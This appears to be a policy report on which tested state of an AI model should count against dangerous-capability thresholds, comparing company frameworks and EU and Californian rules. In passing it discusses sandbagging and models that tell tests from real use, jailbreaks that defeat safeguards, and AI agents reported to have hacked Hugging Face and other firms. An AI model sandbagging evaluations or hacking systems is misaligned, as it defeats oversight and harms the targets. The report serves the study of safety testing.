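# Which version of an AI model should count when a capability threshold triggers regulation

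## What it means to test a model in a given state

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a company's safety framework or a law requires someone to act. These abilities are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Testers give a model tasks from one of these fields and compare its score with the threshold. The developer can release the model with ordinary precautions if it scores below the threshold, but extra duties apply if it reaches or exceeds it.

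The companies that build the models mostly set these levels themselves. METR, a research group that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one, and nine of them used capability thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Governments have started to build on these documents, and California now requires large developers to publish their thresholds. Companies can also change the thresholds they set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

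When a model crosses a threshold, its developer may have to notify a government body. The developer may also have to guard the model's weights more closely and add safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who has access. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a thief who copies them can run it without the developer's filters. If these protections are not ready, the developer has to delay release. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development.

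The last resort is recall, the withdrawal of a model already in use. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its Claude Fable 5 model for every customer after a US order. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the order to have followed the discovery of a way past the model's safeguards. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that month. Recall is largely ineffective for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run, because the developer does not control the copies others already have.

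### One model, several scores

Whether any of these duties begins depends on a test score, which depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show what it can do. The elicitation state is the condition in which they test the model, meaning which safeguards are active and which aids they have added.

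Anthropic's products illustrate the point, because since June 2026 the company has offered its strongest model under two names. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic released Mythos to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable to everyone. When a Fable user sends a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current pair keeps this arrangement.

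Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the September release, gives figures for version 5.1, the pair in between, whose two configurations have identical weights. In one test, the model received a set of known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser and had to turn one into a working exploit, an attack program that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. With safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, or 98.0%. Anthropic reported no such figure for Fable 5.1. Its filters fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so the older Opus 4.8 did the work, and Anthropic concluded that Fable's performance on cyber tasks was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic could therefore truthfully cite either result to describe how good this model is at cyberattacks.

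The state a model is tested in can also change its scores on harmless tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's commentary on the same release, reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. It attributes the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Many models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and users can often switch this reasoning mode on or off. Only 21.2% of the audited papers on such models disclosed in their full text which setting the researchers had used. The papers cover fields such as medicine, law and education, so the figure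 doesn't measure how companies report safety tests, but it does show that academic papers often omit the state in which a model was tested.

### Restraints removed and ability added

Testers can change a model's state by removing restraints or by adding to its ability. Arguments about testing often fail to distinguish between these two changes.

A model can be tested under different degrees of restraint. The most restrained version is the product with all its safeguards on. A jailbroken model is less restrained. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards; it is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class. The least restrained version is the helpful-only model, which developers train to follow instructions and hardly ever refuse, and use for testing. Developers may have to build it specially. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025),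 in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain that a company may train skill and refusal into a model together, so that no earlier, unrestrained version exists to test.

Labels like "safeguards off" can mislead. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had described as tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. Anthropic's September system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but it also reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. For a test of influence campaigns, the company used a separate helpful-only variant. Anthropic seems to mean that Mythos's filters were off while its trained refusals stayed in place.

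The axis of ability starts with the bare model answering questions. Testers can give it tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. They can add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can work as an agent. They can also let it use more computing power on each task, or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further. The purpose of fine-tuning determines which axis it belongs to. Training a model to stop refusing requests removes a restraint, while training it to write exploits adds ability.

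Even a crude aid can change a model's score. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags when it made a single uninterrupted attempt. When the test software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. The model and its safeguards were the same in both runs.

Larger aids have larger effects. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found that changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes of model version for some agentic tasks. They also calculate how small shortfalls compound. If a tester gets nine settings slightly wrong and each error lowers the model's performance by a tenth, the model shows only 39% of its ability (0.9⁹). The calculation treats the settings as independent, which they are not, since a good scaffold can make up for a poor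 prompt. But it explains how competent testers can greatly underestimate a model without making any single large mistake.

That outcome is called under-elicitation, when testing shows less ability than real users or attackers could obtain. A model can produce the same result by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, though Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bowen and colleagues conclude that a safety test gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, because nobody can try every jailbreak or be sure of having drawn out everything the model can do.

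### The threshold rule

In symbols, a threshold rule tells a developer or a regulator to act if

s(M, e) + m ≥ T

where M is the model, e is the elicitation state, s(M, e) is the model's score in that state, and T is the threshold. The term m is the safety margin, the distance below the threshold at which action already starts, to allow for what testing missed. Anthropic's policy, in the version that METR surveyed, had a margin without a number: the company undertook to check that a model's abilities fell "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

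Here is an invented example. T is 50% on a test of cyberattack tasks, and testers examine one model in five states.

| Elicitation state (invented figures) | Score | Verdict if m = 0 | Smallest m that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 2% | No action | 48 points |
| Best known jailbreak | 30% | No action | 20 points |
| Helpful-only, basic tools | 45% | No action | 5 points |
| Helpful-only, strong scaffolding, more computing power | 58% | Act | 0 |
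| The same, after fine-tuning on cyber tasks | 66% | Act | 0 |

With no margin, this model stays under the threshold even with every safeguard removed. The verdict changes only when added ability raises the score from 45% to 58%, so officials who argued only about whether to test with safeguards on or off would miss the deciding question of whether to test with added ability. With a margin of 5 points, the verdict changes at the helpful-only model with basic tools, and with a margin of 20 points, it changes at the jailbreak.

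Suppose the law sets T at 50% but doesn't specify e. The developer tests a helpful-only version with basic tools, reports 45%, and releases the model. A government laboratory with a better scaffold gets 58% and demands new safeguards. Both measured correctly and applied the law as written. Scores across the five states span 64 points, so choosing between 50% and 55% for T matters much less than choosing the state. If legislators leave the state open, whoever chooses it later largely decides whether the model triggers regulation.

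Adding a large margin does not fix a rule that tests only with safeguards on, because the gap between states differs from model to model. A second invented model, weaker and poorly guarded, scores 20% with safeguards on and 25% with every aid the testers have. If regulators add 30 points to the safeguards-on scores, the weak model reaches 50% and triggers action, while the strong one, at 32%, does not.

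The description of the state also needs a date, because scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve after a model's release, and s(M, e) can rise above T without any change to the weights. Under the Anthropic policy in METR's survey, six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation were grounds for a new assessment. A rule also has to define M. A fine-tuned version has different weights from the product on sale, and a helpful-only version may too, so a regulator who relies on either is treating a modified copy as good evidence about the original.

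Naming some methods does not specify e either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% on this point because the company listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use without linking them to the effort attackers might make.

### Capability and risk

A high score shows ability, but ability is only part of what makes harm likely. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Whether a model's answer leads to harm also depends on the skills, money and equipment of the person using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular actor could bring about a particular harm. Each actor starts with some rungs, and AI supplies others. A state laboratory may need only one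 more rung, while a novice may need a dozen, several of them physical.

In biology, performance on a written test can differ greatly from performance in a laboratory. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of model access on completing the multi-stage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows why a test of written protocols can overstate the danger. Cyberattacks have fewer barriers of this kind because the whole operation happens on computers.

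A model's marginal capability gain, which is what it adds beyond the tools and models already available to the actor, also matters. If a free open-weight model can already write the same exploits, a new model can score well above T but add almost nothing.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account, and estimating it requires tests both with and without them. Bowen and colleagues reason that a model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses dangerous requests may be fit for release through a company's own servers, with suitable restrictions, but plainly not as open weights. A model that agrees to every request may do no harm for now if it lacks dangerous abilities, though its developer should worry about the next model.

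Much of the dispute over e comes from disagreement about which of these quantities a threshold is meant to track. Even a single framework can mix them. Microsoft's scale for mass-casualty weapons measures capability, yet METR's extracts show that its lowest level includes a model that does not respond to queries about such weapons, which may be because the model refuses rather than because it lacks the capability.

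Some people would test a model with its safeguards on, since that is the product the public can use. Others would count what a working jailbreak unlocks, because attackers will use the product too. A stricter view favours testing the helpful-only version, because safeguards fail and thieves can copy weights. An even stricter view would require testers to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task first, as a capable attacker with the weights would. People also disagree about whether the budget for scaffolding and computing power should match an ordinary user's or a well-funded attacker's. Others would not choose a single state, and would let a score be high enough to require notification but not a recall.

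## What company safety frameworks promise and what their tests report

Most large developers have promised in writing to test their models at close to full capability. They differ in how much of the elicitation state they commit to in advance, and their published test reports often omit part of it.

### Seven commitments in twelve policies

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies, METR found commitments to avoid under-elicitation in seven: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42. It found none in the policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

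Magic and xAI do have capability thresholds, and METR notes that both rely on quantitative benchmarks far more than most companies do. In the threshold rule, they give a number for T but leave e unspecified. xAI even counts a model's refusals towards some of its thresholds. The seven companies with elicitation commitments say something about e but mostly describe T in words, such as "significantly help" or "meaningful uplift".

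The seven commitments read as follows in the versions that METR compared.

| Company and version | Restraints during testing | Ability added | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | No safety mechanisms | Basic fine-tuning at minimum; scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting considered | A realistic attacker, who may have a jailbreak or stolen weights |
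| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Almost no refusals | Best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be released | The high end of the attackers in its threat model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Thresholds assume no mitigations | Suitable scaffolding and other additions | None named |
| Meta | Not specified | Tools and scaffolding that attackers could find today | The threat actor in each scenario |
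| Microsoft | Not specified | Fine-tuning on the tested ability, or prompting, scaffolding and tools | The actors in each threat model, with their resources |
| Amazon | Separate tests of maximum capability and of safeguards | Not specified | Not specified |
| G42 | Testers try to overcome refusals | Prompting, fine-tuning and agent tools | Not specified |

Microsoft's wording goes furthest on added ability because it covers training a model to do better at the skill being tested. The company can also satisfy it with good prompting and scaffolding, so it is not a promise to fine-tune every time. Amazon's commitment to find the "outer bounds" of a model's critical capabilities sounds stricter than anything else in the table, but the search has no natural stopping point unless the company says whose effort it is imitating. In practice, the budget will determine when it ends.

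Google DeepMind uses a different reference point from the others. Its testers add scaffolding so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Those people include ordinary software developers as well as attackers, and an attacker might put much more effort into one narrow task than any product team would.

Some of these texts have changed since METR's comparison. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still starts from the capability levels at which a model could be dangerous without additional mitigations. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the new version an improvement overall, but still reliant on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Meta has published a more detailed framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of nine AI companies by the Future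 of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Anthropic made the largest change, removing the clause that had placed it among METR's seven.

### OpenAI's change from two scores to one

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, gave each model two scores in every risk category, on a four-step scale from low to critical: a pre-mitigation score for the model without safeguards and a post-mitigation score for the model with them. Pre-mitigation testing was to include versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. If the pre-mitigation score was high, OpenAI was to tighten security around the model's weights.

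Safeguards could therefore lower the score that release depended on. Suppose a model could coach a novice through making a known biological weapon but reliably refused to do so. It would score high before mitigation and perhaps medium after it, and OpenAI could release it based on the second score.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has a single capability level for each field, and safeguards don't lower it. Testers try to approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model. They run it at its most capable settings with the best available scaffolds, and they use a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, even if OpenAI has to train one specially. The model in the example is now rated High and keeps that rating with safeguards in place. OpenAI can still release it, but only after deciding separately that the safeguards "sufficiently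 minimize" the risk.

The practical outcome may be the same under both versions, but a reader of version 2 can tell a weak model from a well-guarded one because the capability level no longer factors in safeguards. One critic's comparison, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the newer text with clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together. It also objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right for release decisions, since OpenAI has said fairly precisely how it will measure the danger but much less precisely how good the protection has to be.

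OpenAI also adjusts its tests to the access that outsiders will have. Its testers fine-tune a model if the company plans to release the weights, but version 2 doesn't require this for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. That reasoning holds as long as nobody steals the weights, since a thief could fine-tune the model too. OpenAI relies on security controls to prevent theft, whereas Anthropic's version 2.2 had testers assume that it might happen.

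Version 2 treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a result just under the threshold is poor evidence that the model is safe. With no fixed margin to follow, OpenAI has to decide how much to allow for the uncertainty. It faced that decision in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. Critical is the highest level in version 2, and METR's extracts show that it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

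As of May 2026, OpenAI had no plan to replace version 2 of its Preparedness Framework with a legal document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published that month to meet Californian and European requirements, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach. The new document sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August, however, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the elicitation standard in version 2 may not last.

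### How Anthropic's testing clause disappeared

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between a model and the next threshold. The buffer gave the safety margin, m in the threshold rule, a definite size.

Anthropic gave up both numbers in October 2024, explaining that specific methods went out of date quickly and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer. Its online history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) also lists where the company fell short in the first year. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). The tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial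 under-elicitation to be low, but these techniques were well known by 2024, and any serious attacker would have used them.

The replacement was a general standard, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, spelled out. Testers had to show that, with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Because Anthropic considered jailbreaks and theft of the weights possible, it said testers should work on models without safety mechanisms that could hide their capabilities, such as refusal training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

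A footnote to version 2.2 added some safety margin for the months after the tests, when someone might modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it and improve it. Anthropic admitted that it could hardly estimate these effects. But if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic considered safeguards at a second stage, once a model had crossed the threshold or might have. It then had to show through red-teaming (simulated attacks) that realistic attackers were very unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the product. Under version 2.2, Anthropic therefore tested the model without safeguards to determine whether extra duties applied, and the product with safeguards to determine whether the company had met them.

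Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 as version 3.0. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July 8, has no clause on elicitation and no instruction to test without safeguards. Neither appears in Appendix B, which only explains what remains of the company's older system of numbered safety levels. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and to publishing its capability evaluations with their results. The company chooses each time which state of the model to test.

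Anthropic's stated reason is that AI is moving too fast for it to specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that, with this flexibility, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. This matters to a regulator because version 3.4 lacks the commitment about removing safeguards that an outsider could check against a test report under version 2.2.

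Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework does not obviously fill the gap. The company published it in December 2025 to meet California's transparency law, and calls its scaling policy voluntary. In the announcement, Anthropic describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and its approach to mitigations, protecting weights and handling incidents, but does not mention what state a model will be in when testers examine it.

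### From capability tests to risk reports

Instead of following a fixed procedure, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. For every threat, the company describes what its models can do and which mitigations it has in place, then analyses the remaining risk. It also discusses whether any model has crossed a threshold and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. A model significantly more capable than its predecessors gets its own analysis when it is released.

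Jailbreaks and stolen weights were the reason to test an unguarded model in version 2.2 of the policy, but in version 3.4 they are dangers that a developer should argue it has under control. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends a strong case that jailbreaks cannot get round the protections reliably and for long, together with precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic expects to meet this "industry-wide" recommendation for this class of model but does not guarantee that it will.

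A good argument for the change is that a capability score is a poor guide to harm once nearly every new model is above the threshold. A company that measured only capability would report the same alarming result with every release, and readers could not tell whether its protections were getting better or worse. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small.

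Residual risk is much harder to check than capability because a mistake about either the unguarded model or its safeguards carries through to the result. If testers fail to draw out the model's full capabilities, the assessment will start from too low an estimate, even if the safeguards are excellent and honestly described. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review.

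Anthropic has so far kept testing unguarded models after removing the clause. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets show that Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the spring of 2026, for its biological and chemical tests, with tools and extended reasoning. The September system card for version 5.1 also gives results for Mythos with its filters off. However, Anthropic could now stop this testing without breaking its policy.

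### What the companies disclose

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models. It found no disclosures from five of them: Meta (for Llama 4), xAI (for Grok-4), and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have done more than they published. Meta's framework had already committed the company to account for the tools that attackers might use, but outsiders could not tell from its reporting on Llama 4 whether it had done so.

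The other three reported more. Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its weapons tests and improved its prompts by studying failed attempts. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at its cybersecurity tasks, with tools and scaffolding, but the comparison lists no helpful-only version. OpenAI wrote that it had applied custom training, scaffolding and prompting to GPT-5 "where relevant", but it did not specify which tests received which treatment, so readers could not tell which state of the model produced any particular score.

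In the 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to June 3, five of nine companies reported some elicitation. Meta, which had previously reported none, gave one of the fuller accounts, covering helpful-only versions, tools and repeated attempts. xAI reported only tests with safeguards removed. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the French company Mistral still reported no elicitation. Several of these four are known for open-weight models, for which OpenAI's standard would call for fine-tuning.

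No entry for any of the nine companies lists fine-tuning on a dangerous task. Critics have long complained that such fine-tuning is rare. The Institute does not grade Microsoft, whose framework explicitly mentions it, or Amazon or G42, so the comparison can't show whether those three companies do what their frameworks promise.

### The state behind each result

The grading sheets also make it possible to trace the main verdicts of early 2026 to the conditions that produced them.

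| Model and field | Company's verdict | State in which it was tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, biology and chemistry | Possibly over the threshold for known weapons; below the one for novel weapons | Several versions, some helpful-only; tools and extended reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7, cyberattacks | Roughly level with Opus 4.6; no formal threshold | Default effort, extended reasoning off, but with a tool for thinking between steps |
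| GPT-5.5, biology and chemistry | High, below Critical | Several pre-release versions; tools in some tests; outside researchers had a version with fewer refusals and no content filter |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | High, below Critical | A version representative of the launch model and one with fewer refusals; attack tools and repeated attempts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, weapons | Below the alert threshold | Deep Think, a mode with more reasoning |
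| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyberattacks | At the alert threshold, below the critical level | With and without Deep Think; tools and scaffolding |
| Meta's Muse Spark, biology and chemistry | High risk without mitigations, moderate or lower with them | Standard, helpful-only and product versions; no outside tools in the sensitive tests |

Meta's verdict is the easiest to interpret because it rates the model both with and without mitigations, much like the pair of scores that OpenAI abandoned in 2025. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without mitigations, and it gave the model a lower rating with them. Meta ran its most sensitive tests on an isolated cluster without external tools, and acknowledged that the results were a lower-bound estimate. The missing tools did not affect the verdict because the model reached the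 high-risk level anyway, but they could have if it had fallen just short.

The cybersecurity results are harder to compare, partly because the companies count success differently. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the Cybench security puzzles on a single attempt. On its own professional-level puzzles, OpenAI credited GPT-5.5 with a success if any of 12 attempts worked. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a puzzle on each try has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent tries (1 − 0.8¹²). The 12-attempt count is probably more realistic for an attacker who can check whether an exploit works and keep trying, but a single attempt is more realistic where each failure would alert the target.

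While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities but not its other abilities. Any such reduction is built into the weights, so testers cannot switch it off as they would a filter, and a helpful-only version might not remove it. A lower cyber score is accurate if the ability is gone, but if it is only suppressed, an attacker with the weights might be able to train it back, and Anthropic's tests would not reveal that at their default settings.

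More computing power does not always raise a score. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse at cyberattack tasks with Deep Think mode than without it, after accounting for the extra cost of reasoning. A framework that required testing only in the model's most powerful setting could therefore have understated the danger, so testing in both modes was the sounder choice. The model reached the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets below the critical level to provide an early warning and a safety margin.

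Google DeepMind's report also shows that test results may correspond only loosely to the product. The company changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, although it described the changes. Much of the detail on scaffolding comes from the report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The company's tests of AI research ability left out two of the seven tasks in a standard set because they needed internet access.

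For the automation of AI research, Anthropic has largely moved away from test scores. It based its conclusion that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold on the trend in its models' general capabilities and on its responsible scaling officer's judgment of how staff used the model day to day. It reported task-based tests only for context. Daily use by staff is in one respect very strong elicitation, since the company's own engineers have every reason to get the most out of the model and months to learn how. But nobody outside the company can repeat it, and there is no defined state of the model that a regulator could write into a rule.

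Trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the model have also become rarer. Anthropic describes them as part of its general process for assessing weapons risk and ran two for Opus 4.6, but none for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. It also found no mention of an independent review to verify any of the nine companies' own dangerous-capability tests. Outside groups run their own tests on some of these models, but for the companies' headline results, readers have to rely on the developer's own account of what state the model was in when tested.

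## What laws and government evaluators require

Laws on advanced AI mostly cover developers based on how much computing power they used to train a model. That amount is the same whether the model's safeguards are on or off, so legislators can set a threshold without mentioning elicitation. The choice of version matters when a covered developer has to show how dangerous its model is. The European Union has a fairly detailed rule on which version to use, while California leaves the choice to developers and the US government keeps its own test secret.

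| Regime | What brings a model or developer under it | Version to test | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | At least 10²⁵ training operations | Elicited to match likely attackers and likely use | New safeguards, delay, restriction or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | At least 10²⁶ training operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer decides | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework |
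| US Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Not public | A 30-day window for voluntary government access |

Both compute figures are counts of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and come from Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies. A compute threshold is easy to check but is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, also starts from compute, but acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. Legislators who adopted a capability threshold would have to specify how to elicit the capabilities.

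### Europe's rule on elicitation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how they can do this. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, according to Kodama and Chen, while Meta has declined and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

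Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, so a company can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors do the same. The appendix gives test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering only as examples. A developer that could elicit a model's full capabilities without fine-tuning would not break the rule.

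Whatever techniques testers choose, they must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the company's own risk scenarios. They must also at least match the way people are expected to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding and tools. Expected use includes products the company is planning or considering, as well as known uses of similar models that it cannot rule out for its own.

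The hypothetical model from earlier in this report, which has a threshold of 50%, shows how the two minimums interact. Suppose its developer's only scenario involves a novice with basic tools. The helpful-only version scores 45% with those tools, so the developer might conclude that the model is below the threshold. But if customers will run the model inside strong scaffolding with plenty of computing power, the expected-use minimum requires testers to provide the same, and the score rises to 58%. Testing only the developer's scenario would have missed this danger because it assumes too weak an attacker.

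It doesn't catch every such danger. The 66% score came from fine-tuning on cyber tasks, which ordinary customers may never do. Whether the Code calls for that test depends largely on whether the company has written a scenario in which someone steals the weights or can fine-tune the model in another way. Signatories write these scenarios themselves and decide how detailed to make them.

The Code describes the attacker much more concretely in its requirements for protecting model weights. Companies must defend against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 3.2 has no such figures. A regulator could reasonably ask a company why its testers assumed a much weaker attacker than its security team did, but the Code does not require the two assumptions to match.

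Appendix 3.2 mostly concerns added ability, while Appendix 3.4, on the resources testers need, addresses safeguards. Testers should have adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". A company therefore has no explicit duty to build a helpful-only version. But it must pay for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. A company that tested only a heavily guarded product and reported refusals as inability would have trouble reconciling that with its duty to minimise under-elicitation.

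These standards apply to the full assessment that a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, companies also run lighter checks at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These checks need not follow Appendix 3, which makes frequent testing practical, but an under-elicited check could miss the rise in ability that should have prompted a full assessment.

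There is little public evidence of compliance. xAI, for example, has signed the chapter, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no disclosures on elicitation from xAI or four other companies. xAI may still have complied with the Code, because signatories report their methods to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the Institute reviewed only public disclosures.

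### Which versions count as the model

Of these regimes, the Code comes closest to directly specifying which version counts. Its glossary explains that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a company assesses systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

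This definition would cover both Anthropic's widely used Fable and its less guarded Mythos. It would probably also cover a helpful-only variant that Anthropic keeps for testing. The company could not assess Fable alone and treat the others as separate models.

When a signatory compares two models, however, "model" means a single version, and the glossary doesn't specify which. The choice matters because a signatory can skip outside evaluation of a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the signatory must know of no difference in capabilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Testing both models with their filters on could hide an increase in ability. The benchmarks have to follow the Code's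 evaluation rules, which should prevent this, but the glossary would be clearer if it named the version.

The Code exempts a model from its security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is a test of marginal capability gain, since stealing such a model would give a thief little beyond what anyone can already download. The result again depends on elicitation. A company that tests its own model lightly and the open-weight model with good scaffolding could claim an exemption it doesn't deserve.

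Article 3(63) of the Act, which Kodama and Chen quote, could support the opposite view. Its definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read alone, it might exclude an unguarded version that a company uses only in its laboratory. The Commission may soon have to take a position on this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it could open investigations of the two companies as early as December 2026, over AI agents that hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts the testing behind these incidents outside the Act, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

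The exemption seems strongest for a model that no customer can use yet. Once a company sells a version, it is harder to argue that a copy with the same weights but no safeguards is a different model, especially if the company has signed the Code, which counts both. But the Code is guidance on how to comply with the Act, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so its glossary can't determine what the Act covers.

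### From a capability tier to a release decision

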